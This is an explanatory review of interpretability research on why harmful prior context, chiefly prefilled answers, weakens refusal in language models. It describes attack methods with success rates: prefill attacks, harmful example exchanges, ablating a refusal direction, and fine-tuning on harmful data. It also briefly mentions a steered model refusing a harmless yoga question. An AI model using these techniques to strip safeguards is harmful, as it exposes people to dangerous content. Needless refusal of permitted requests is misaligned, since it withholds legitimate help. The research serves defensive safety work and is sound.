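# How harmful prior context suppresses refusal inside language models

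## How refusal is measured inside a language model, and what counts as harmful prior context

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece based on all the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for help with harmful acts. After this training, the model will usually decline a harmful request that arrives with no earlier context, but with the same weights it will often comply if the preceding text already contains harm or compliance.

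In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, on 100 harmful requests. The model refused all 100 when they came alone, but only 3 when Kwon fixed the first few words of its answer as an agreement to help. A 14-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained heavily for safety went from refusing all requests to refusing 15%. Both models are small compared with commercial systems.

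### Three forms of prior context

Prior context is all the text a model has processed before it produces the next token, including its own earlier output. Researchers study three forms of harmful prior context, using different experiments for each.

One kind of harmful prior context is a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer that the model must continue. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) defines a prefill by position. Ordinarily, if the answer starts at position p, the model chooses every piece of text from p onwards. With a prefill, somebody else fixes the first k pieces and the model chooses only from position p + k onwards, with probabilities that depend on both the request and the fixed pieces. The prefill may be a few words of agreement or several sentences of a harmful answer, and it leaves the request unchanged.

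Example exchanges are question-and-answer pairs, placed in the prompt before the real request, in which an assistant complies with harmful questions. The model wrote none of these answers. The technique borrows from the ordinary, useful practice of showing a model how to do a task by giving it a few worked examples.

The remaining form of harmful prior context is real conversation history, in which the model wrote its own earlier turns. The conversation may have moved towards harm gradually, in steps that each looked small.

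The three forms differ in who wrote the compliant text and where it appears. A prefill comes after the request, while example exchanges and conversation history come before it. Position determines which internal states the added text can affect, so a finding about prefills does not necessarily hold for the other two forms.

### Toxic prompts and toxic continuations before safety training

Earlier text influenced what language models wrote even before refusal training existed. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut about 100,000 sentences of English web text in half and gave the first halves to five language models that had learned only to predict text. Each model continued each prompt 25 times. The researchers scored the prompts and continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful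 enough to drive people out of a discussion, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. Results for the other four models were similar.

The "at least one in 25" measure can be high even when few continuations are toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, 50% would correspond to a little under 3% per continuation and 87% to about 8%. A toxic opening therefore made a toxic continuation considerably more likely, but most continuations were still not toxic.

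In the original human sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08). These sentences are a biased baseline for judging whether models echo their prompts more than people do, because Gehman and colleagues picked them to cover the whole range of toxicity. The offensive part of a sentence usually sits in one half, so a toxic first half made a clean second half more likely. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a model of 1.2 trillion parameters, gives this explanation for why human continuations became less toxic as prompts became more toxic. The model's continuation toxicity closely followed prompt toxicity across 10,000 prompts.

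*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, compares models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The toxicity of a model's continuations tracked the toxicity of the prompt more closely in larger models, though this effect levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with model size.

Another test in the same report supports that reading. The DeepMind researchers began the conversation with a passage describing a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. Toxicity then tended to fall slightly as models grew, except for the most toxic questions. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments, so the ability to identify toxic text grew along with the tendency to continue it. The largest model reached an AUC of about 0.76 after seeing 20 labelled examples. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic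 comment above a harmless one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Training after pretraining makes models less likely to continue toxic prompts with toxic text, but doesn't eliminate the tendency. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report a toxicity probability of 98.75% on toxic prompts for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 62.79% for the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral 7B, the figures are 99.50% and 79.26%. The study is small and defines its metric loosely, so the drop between versions is more reliable than the absolute numbers. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports a correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity of 0.44 in instruction-tuned models and 0.49 in models tuned on human preferences. Among highly toxic prompts alone, where safety training would be expected to have the most effect, the correlations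 fall to 0.18 and 0.16.

### Tokens, layers and the one-way flow of information

The pieces of text that a model reads and writes are tokens, usually words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer at position i, leaving out some technical detail, as two additions:

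x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from other positions through several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones, then adds the weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

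Chat models process a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template adds formatting tokens in a fixed pattern to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The tokens that open the model's turn are called the assistant header. They carry no content of their own, but refusal depends on them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the formatting tokens that follow the request and found that Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96.0%. Many experiments therefore read hidden states at these positions.

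In the attention formula, the state at position i draws only on positions 1 to i, so later tokens cannot alter it. Much of the later evidence depends on this restriction. If a request fills positions 1 to 20, a header fills 21 to 25 and a prefill fills 26 to 30, changing the prefill does not change the hidden states at positions 1 to 25 in any layer. The prefill has its effect when the model chooses token 31 from the state at position 30, which can draw on all thirty positions.

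Kwon calls the request's own state "bit-for-bit identical" with and without the prefill, and notes that this follows from the architecture rather than from an experiment. A successful prefill therefore can't have worked by erasing the model's record of the request. Experimenters can still test whether the request's states represented it as harmful in the first place, and how later positions use that information. Example exchanges and conversation history, however, come before the request, so attention can carry their content into the request's states and change them.

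### Directions, probes and patching

A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and researchers look for a direction among them, a line along which some property such as harmfulness varies. The usual method is the difference in means. It takes the hidden states of a model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and position, averages each set, and subtracts:

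r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length one that keeps only the direction. The projection of a hidden state h onto r̂, written h·r̂, measures how far h extends in that direction. Researchers often use this number as a harm signal or a refusal signal, depending on which property they take r̂ to represent.

For example, in two dimensions, if the harmful requests average (3, 1) and the harmless ones average (1, 1), then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). A new state (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, close to the harmful average of 3. Its second coordinate, 4, is unlike anything in either set but doesn't affect the projection. Some studies instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the state. Here it is 2.5/4.72, or about 0.53, and the large second coordinate lowers it.

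Two interventions follow from the same vector. Ablation removes a direction from the state:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

In the example, (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4). The result lies at zero along the line, which is not the harmless average of 1, so ablation deletes the measured quantity and does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. Steering adds the direction with some chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αr̂

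With α = 2, it moves the harmless average (1, 1) onto the harmful average (3, 1). Recent work has hardly changed these formulas. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same three, but computes r from prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. What r can represent depends on the two sets of prompts, because the subtraction captures any average difference between them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. Kwon trained one to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions at the last token before the answer, and it reached an AUC of 0.996 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because a probe can score this well by detecting vocabulary instead of harm, Kwon also tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain alarming words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe gave these questions an average of 0.21, which suggests that it was not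 merely detecting alarming words. But it gave harmful XSTest requests only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for requests phrased like its training data, so it had learned to recognize harm as that dataset phrases it.

Yang and colleagues note that a probe can recover information from a hidden state without establishing that the information influences what the model does. This is true even of a perfect probe. To test influence, an experimenter has to change the state and watch the output. Ablation, steering and patching all do this. Patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another.

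Patching needs careful controls, as Kwon's study shows. With a prefill in place, Kwon overwrote the hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state from harmful requests, and refusal returned in 100% of cases. Patching in the average state from harmless requests also restored refusal in 100% of cases. Refusal returned because the overwriting broke the continuation, regardless of what the patch contained, so the first result was not evidence that the patch had restored a lost harm signal.

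### Deciding what counts as a refusal

All of these experiments need to count refusals. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of common apologies and disclaimers, and *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) still uses this method, with ten fixed strings. Phrase matching can wrongly count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps, and it can wrongly count incoherent text as compliance because the text contains no apology. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

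Many later studies report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills, usually as judged by a classifier. When an answer is prefilled, the model did not write part of the harmful text, so Yang and colleagues have their classifier judge only the model's continuation.

### The refusal direction

Most later work starts from a claim that Arditi and colleagues made in 2024 using these tools. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every formatting token after the instruction. They then kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set with the least effect on the model's other behavior.

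They then tested the effects of removing and adding the vector. Ablating it at all layers and positions sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always declined, and the answers contained the unsafe content. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model, asked about the physical benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. The vector therefore influences refusal and does not merely correlate with it. Removing the vector barely changed general ability, with Llama-3 70B scoring 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before.

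One result in the paper suggests that refusal does not depend on this direction alone, because text before a request can still prevent most harmful answers after the direction is removed. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% when the request stood alone. The rate was 22.6% when the request followed the model's default system prompt, a passage of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, whose system prompt is minimal, the rate was 74.8% without the prompt and 79.2% with it. Further checks by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording of the prompts does not fully explain the difference between the model families.

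Later studies have found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identified cones of directions that each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way.

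It is also unclear what the original direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method could not distinguish these possibilities because a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful instructions and answers nearly all harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets therefore mixes the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues have since found that these are partly separate signals.

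## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate signals

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, both of which were almost entirely missing from Arditi and colleagues' prompts. The hidden states for an answered harmful request should resemble those for other harmful requests if they track harm, and those for answered harmless requests if they track the model's decision.

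### The end of the request and the tokens after it

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token after it, just before the answer begins. Both positions can draw on the whole request, so the only extra input at the later one is the formatting tokens.

Removing that formatting reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2, which were smaller drops than in Llama-3. Both models still refused most requests, so refusal does not strictly require the formatting tokens. Removing them also creates an input format that was rare in training, which could weaken refusal by itself.

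To find out what each position represents, the researchers averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and, separately, those of answered harmless requests. They then scored any other hidden state h by which average it was closer to:

s(h) = cos(h, mean(refused harmful)) − cos(h, mean(answered harmless))

A positive score places h nearer the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the harmful requests that the models had answered scored mostly positive and the harmless requests that they had refused scored mostly negative, so the states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. Tests of neighbouring token positions showed that only the last token of the request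 grouped both kinds of request by harmfulness in all three models.

The exceptions also differ from the ordinary cases in where the requests came from. Models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, so many of the answered harmful requests came from a third set, Sorry-Bench, which covers topics that models refuse less reliably. The refused harmless requests all came from XSTest. Differences in topic or severity could therefore explain some of the grouping at either position alone. They explain the reversal less well, because the same kinds of request moved from one group to the other within a few tokens.

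### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction and a refusal direction at each layer, both as differences in means:

v_harm = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the last token of the request

v_refuse = mean(refused) − mean(answered), at the last formatting token

The two formulas compare much the same prompts at different positions, because the models refused most of the harmful requests behind the averages and answered the harmless ones. The evidence for calling one direction "harm" and the other "refusal" therefore comes from the exceptions described above and from the effects of adding each direction to hidden states.

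Adding either direction to harmless requests can cause refusal. In Llama-3, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Qwen2 and Llama-2, the harm direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. A stronger harm signal therefore does not always lead to refusal.

Both directions push ordinary answers the same way, so the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would push opposite ways. In this task, called reply inversion, they followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm therefore has to give the word that sounds like compliance.

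The model normally answers "No" for harmless requests and "Certainly" for harmful ones. Adding the harm direction on harmless requests changed many answers to "Certainly", as if the requests had become harmful, and subtracting it on harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction on harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it on harmful requests did not change "Certainly" to "No". Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", although the requests were no more harmful. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect whether the model uses declining or agreeing words, whatever those words mean in context.

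The comparison is flawed because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions at different tokens. They added the harm direction only to tokens before the extra question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the formatting at the end. A vector added to the last few tokens can directly affect the next word, while one added only to the request can affect it only through later processing, so some of the difference between the two directions may come from where they were added. They also had to reword the question for some models, which otherwise ignored it and answered the original request.

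A further test avoids the placement problem by adding every direction to the same tokens, those before the question. The researchers computed each direction as the difference between harmful and harmless requests at a different token position. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last token of the request most effectively changed "No" to "Certainly". This supports the claim that the harm signal is clearest at the end of the request, but does not show that it exists only there.

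The harm signal also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting this harm direction made the model answer "No" to all harmful requests in that category. Subtracting a direction computed from requests about political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting one averaged over all categories did so for 52%. A study that measures harm along one average direction may therefore miss some of the harm that the model represents.

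### From harm features to refusal features

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer breakdown than a difference in means. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of vectors from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here b is a constant vector, and each vector v is a feature whose strength in the current state is a. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features, so most strengths are zero for any given state. There are more features than coordinates. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has eight times as many. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is strongest. One feature might respond to words about explosives, and another to the start of an apology.

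*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used such features to study how harm leads to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers took the ten features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, estimated how much each one affected the first word of the answer, and kept the most influential. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were kept for every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They treated the features specific to some categories as harm features.

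Suppressing the refusal features made the models comply far more often than suppressing the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the category under test. To test whether the harm features influence the refusal features, the researchers multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the formatting tokens before the answer. The refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features weakened them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, also dropped much further than with random features.

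This is causal evidence that harm features influence refusal features, and it agrees with the order that Zhao and colleagues inferred from token positions. The evidence that the features are labelled correctly is weaker. Yeo and colleagues classed a feature as a refusal feature if it appeared in every category, so a feature that represents danger in general would be included. They also began with features close to the refusal direction, which excludes any harm features far from it. Multiplying feature strengths by −3 also pushes the hidden state outside its usual range, because the strengths are normally zero or positive.

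In Llama, suppressing the harm features cut the refusal features by about half, but on its own rarely made the model comply. A model can evidently still refuse after its measured refusal signal has fallen a lot, which matters for interpreting later measurements.

### Does refusal follow harm or alarming words?

Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so a model might refuse the words and not the harm. Kwon tested this by sorting existing prompts into four groups of 120, according to whether they were harmful and whether they contained words from a list of alarming terms. Kwon fixed the list and the labels before looking at the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B responded as follows:

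| Prompts | Refused | Average harm-probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

Whether a harmful request contained alarming words made no difference to refusal or to the harm signal. Both groups of harmful requests came from AdvBench, so they share a style. But Kwon selected prompts that already lacked the words instead of editing the words out of the others, so the two groups could still differ in topic.

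The comparison between the harmless groups is weaker because the alarming-sounding prompts all came from XSTest and the plain ones all came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The 51-point gap between them therefore includes any effect of the source, and Kwon treats it as an upper bound on the effect of vocabulary.

The model refused every prompt in both harmful groups, so alarming words could not raise the rate. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, so vocabulary had a small effect. Whether a prompt was harmful had a much larger effect, since SmolLM2 refused only 12% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

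These results are consistent with harm and refusal being partly separate signals. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more than half of the harmless but alarming prompts even though its harm signal for them was low, the same pattern Zhao and colleagues found in refused harmless requests. For harmful requests, though, the harm signal and refusal rose together.

### Why a low cosine can mislead

In an earlier version of the analysis, Kwon made the stronger claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon based this on two directions computed from XSTest alone, one from harmful and harmless prompts and the other from refused and answered prompts. The cosine between them was only about 0.1 in the deeper layers. Kwon withdrew the claim because of the four-group test. The model had refused many of the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest, so the refusal direction partly measured vocabulary.

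A small example shows how the choice of prompts can produce a low cosine. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the prompt is harmful, and the second is 1 if it contains alarming words. The model refuses any prompt that has either property. Half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones contain alarming words, so the harm direction is (1, 0).

With 20 harmful and 80 harmless prompts, the model refuses 60 prompts, whose average is about (0.33, 0.83), and answers 40, whose average is (0, 0). The refusal direction is therefore about (0.33, 0.83), and its cosine with the harm direction is 0.37. With 80 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, the refusal direction becomes (0.89, 0.56) and the cosine rises to 0.85. The model follows the same rule both times, so the cosine rises only because the mix of prompts changed.

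Two directions with a low cosine can also predict the same outcome about equally well. In another experiment, Kwon used a weak prefill that left a model refusing 41 harmful prompts and complying with 29. The direction separating these two groups had a cosine of 0.06 with the harm direction. It predicted which prompts the model would refuse with an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the harm direction.

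A low cosine also does not rule out influence, because later layers can turn activity along one direction into activity along another. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between their two directions in Llama-2, and found that adding either one can cause refusal. Kwon's mistake does not directly apply to their work, because they derived their refusal direction mainly from refused harmful requests, not refused harmless ones. But they measured the two directions at different tokens, where the model might represent the same property differently. The grouping of the exceptions and the reply-inversion test are better evidence for their claim than the low cosine.

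### One refusal direction or several

The refusal signal has a similar measurement problem, because the direction depends on which refusals a researcher uses to compute it. The 11 categories that Joad and colleagues studied include not only harmful requests but also questions that lack necessary information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so chance variation could have lowered these cosines. The researchers checked for this by recomputing directions from separate samples when they had enough prompts.

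Steering along these directions has similar effects, but the similarity is less informative at high strength. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse more than 90% of prompts, whether harmful or harmless. At lower strengths, steering showed the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, although the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests took effect more gradually.

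Ablating the directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single category ended at most 14.1% of the refusals of harmful prompts. In Qwen-7B, the figure ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, depending on the category. Joad and colleagues also computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. Removing it ended 87.1% of the refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama-3 and 81.1% in Gemma. The categories therefore share a component, which a varied set of prompts captures better than a narrow one. This may partly explain why Arditi and colleagues could suppress so much refusal with one vector.

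Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger set, including features linked to legal disclaimers, was active in only one or a few. They measured these features just before the answer begins, so the shared features relate more to the decision to refuse than to the earlier recognition of harm.

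Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt called for refusal on safety grounds, and another called for refusal because the model could not know the answer, for example because the prompt asked about something fictional. The other two were reworded versions of these that the model could properly answer. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with versions they had trained further to give both kinds of refusal.

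The safety and knowledge refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them, with a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add no evidence because they can be calculated from the cosine. For a cosine of c, the projection is √((1 + c)/2), which gives 0.95 when c is 0.79.

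Son and colleagues trained a probe on safety refusals, and it distinguished knowledge refusals from their answerable versions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two kinds of refusal became pronounced in the last few layers, where the safety side favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

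This result need not conflict with the finding that harm recognition comes before refusal, because the two concern different token positions. Son and colleagues measured hidden states only at the last token before the answer. The model might recognise harm at the end of the request, use that information later to refuse, and settle on the wording of its reason in the final layers. Son and colleagues also kept only the prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so their cases were unusually clear.

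Kwon ran a stricter search for a refusal direction, using only the 70 harmful prompts split by the weak prefill, so that the direction could not separate refused from answered prompts by whether they were harmful. The best single direction at any layer predicted the model's decision with an AUC of 0.727, while a probe that could use the whole hidden state reached about 0.85. The 95% interval for this gain is wide, from 0.05 to 0.33. Larger and smaller Qwen models showed a similar gain, but SmolLM2 showed none, so refusal may lie along a single direction in some models and several in others.

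These findings limit what researchers can conclude from a change in the refusal signal. If the signal falls when prior context is added, the model may have become less inclined to refuse. But it may also be about to refuse for a different reason, or the remaining signal may still be enough for a refusal, as it often was in Llama when Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features. Researchers therefore need to check the model's answers as well as its hidden states. A full probe, or directions from several kinds of refusal, would detect changes that one direction misses.

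### Where the path from harm to refusal can fail

If the harm signal helps to produce refusal but doesn't guarantee it, a model could comply with a harmful request because it failed to recognise the harm. Both the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal that depends on it would then be low. Zhao and colleagues found low harm signals for some harmful requests that used persuasive framing.

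In other cases, the model may represent the harm without this raising the refusal signal. The harm signal would be high at the end of the request, but the refusal signal would be low at the assistant header. Many of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered fit this description, as does the steering result in Qwen2 and Llama-2, where raising the harm signal often failed to produce a refusal.

A model may also form a strong refusal signal before its answer begins and then comply because later text overrides that signal. If the model would otherwise refuse a request, a prefill can work only in this way, because it comes after the request and the header and cannot change their hidden states. Example exchanges and conversation history come before the request, so they could cause any of these failures.

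## What happens when a harmful answer has already been started

A prefill takes effect only as the model continues from the forced text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training does little to prepare a model for this. It mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the later ones largely unchanged. They called this shallow safety alignment.

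### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then added refusal openings to the answers of base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Without these openings, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When its answers opened with a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Even a base model has learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely.

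To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model at every token of a set of prepared harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability the chat model assigns to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability the base model assigns to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Both models are given the request and the harmful answer up to that point. If their probabilities are identical, D is zero. If only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 0.99 under the chat model and 0.01 under the base model, D is about 4.5. For both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

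The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the first harmful token, h₁. The second factor may still be close to one, and it is the only factor that matters when a prefill supplies h₁.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people, who have no reason to write half a harmful procedure and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, which leaves few harmful continuations for training to penalise.

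Later work looks for the cause in the mathematics of training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that when later tokens follow consistently from earlier ones, the first training update mainly changes the model's behaviour at the early tokens. Its behaviour at later tokens changes little, so the next update also acts mainly on the early ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to token position instead. An early token influences every prediction after it, so the parameters behind it receive a training signal from many of those predictions, while those behind a late token receive a signal only from its own.

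Safety training is also easiest to undo at the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the training with a penalty that held the first five tokens close to their original probabilities and constrained later tokens only weakly. After this training, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

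### Training on recovery from harmful openings

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tested was to train on the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The text is incoherent, since it breaks off a harmful answer and apologises, and this is why neither human writers nor the model itself would normally produce it. The training minimises

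α · E[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

The first term rewards refusal after a harmful opening. The second keeps the model from changing its behaviour on harmless requests, where x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ is the model's own earlier answer. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100.

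The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-2's chat version before and after this training.

| Tokens of a harmful answer in the prefill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as intended. Usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison against an older model, the share of the trained model's answers that a judge preferred was 49.5%, down from 51.8% before the training. All four prefills were within the 100 tokens that the training covered, so the test does not show whether a model trained this way would recover from a much longer prefill.

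The training also helped against attacks that don't directly set the opening of the answer. The success rate of attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. The model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

This success is some reason to prefer the explanation based on consistency to the one based on position. If late tokens were hard to train just because they come late, a few hundred examples should have had little effect on them. But a model that has never seen a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer gives it a very low probability, so the refusal produces a large error, and a strong training signal, wherever it occurs.

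*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every recent open model it tested was still vulnerable to prefills. For most of them, the success rate was nearly 100% when an attacker could choose among all the study's prefills.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) approaches the same problem by having the model write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, and only then its reply. The trained model differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment and most near the decision, after which the difference gradually shrinks. Overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe, depending on which decision the researchers insert. The model's behaviour therefore still depends heavily on a few tokens it has already written, though these are now the decision rather than the opening of a refusal.

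### Reading harm and refusal token by token

Shallow alignment describes a model's outputs. Yang and colleagues studied what happens inside the model as it reads a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026. The lens estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

A model converts only its final hidden states into scores for words. Applying the same conversion to a middle layer, a method known as the logit lens, assumes that the middle layer already uses the coordinates of the last one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that this often fails in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens first translates the state with a matrix of average derivatives:

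J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t), over many texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Each entry records how much one coordinate of the final state changes, on average, when one coordinate of the middle-layer state changes slightly. The average covers the same position and all later ones. The lens multiplies a hidden state h by this matrix and applies the model's usual conversion:

lens(h) = softmax( W · Norm(J h) )

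W holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, Norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Suppose a middle layer represents a coming apology in its first coordinate. Later layers double this value and move it to the second coordinate, which W links to the word "sorry". The lens translates the middle-layer state (3, 0) into (0, 6) and gives "sorry" a high probability. The logit lens would instead give a high probability to whichever word the first coordinate represents in the last layer.

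Because J is an average, the result describes what a state tends to make the model say across many contexts, which may differ from what the state does in a particular context. The result is also a linear approximation to a nonlinear network, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* derives how far the nonlinearity can move it from the best possible linear reading.

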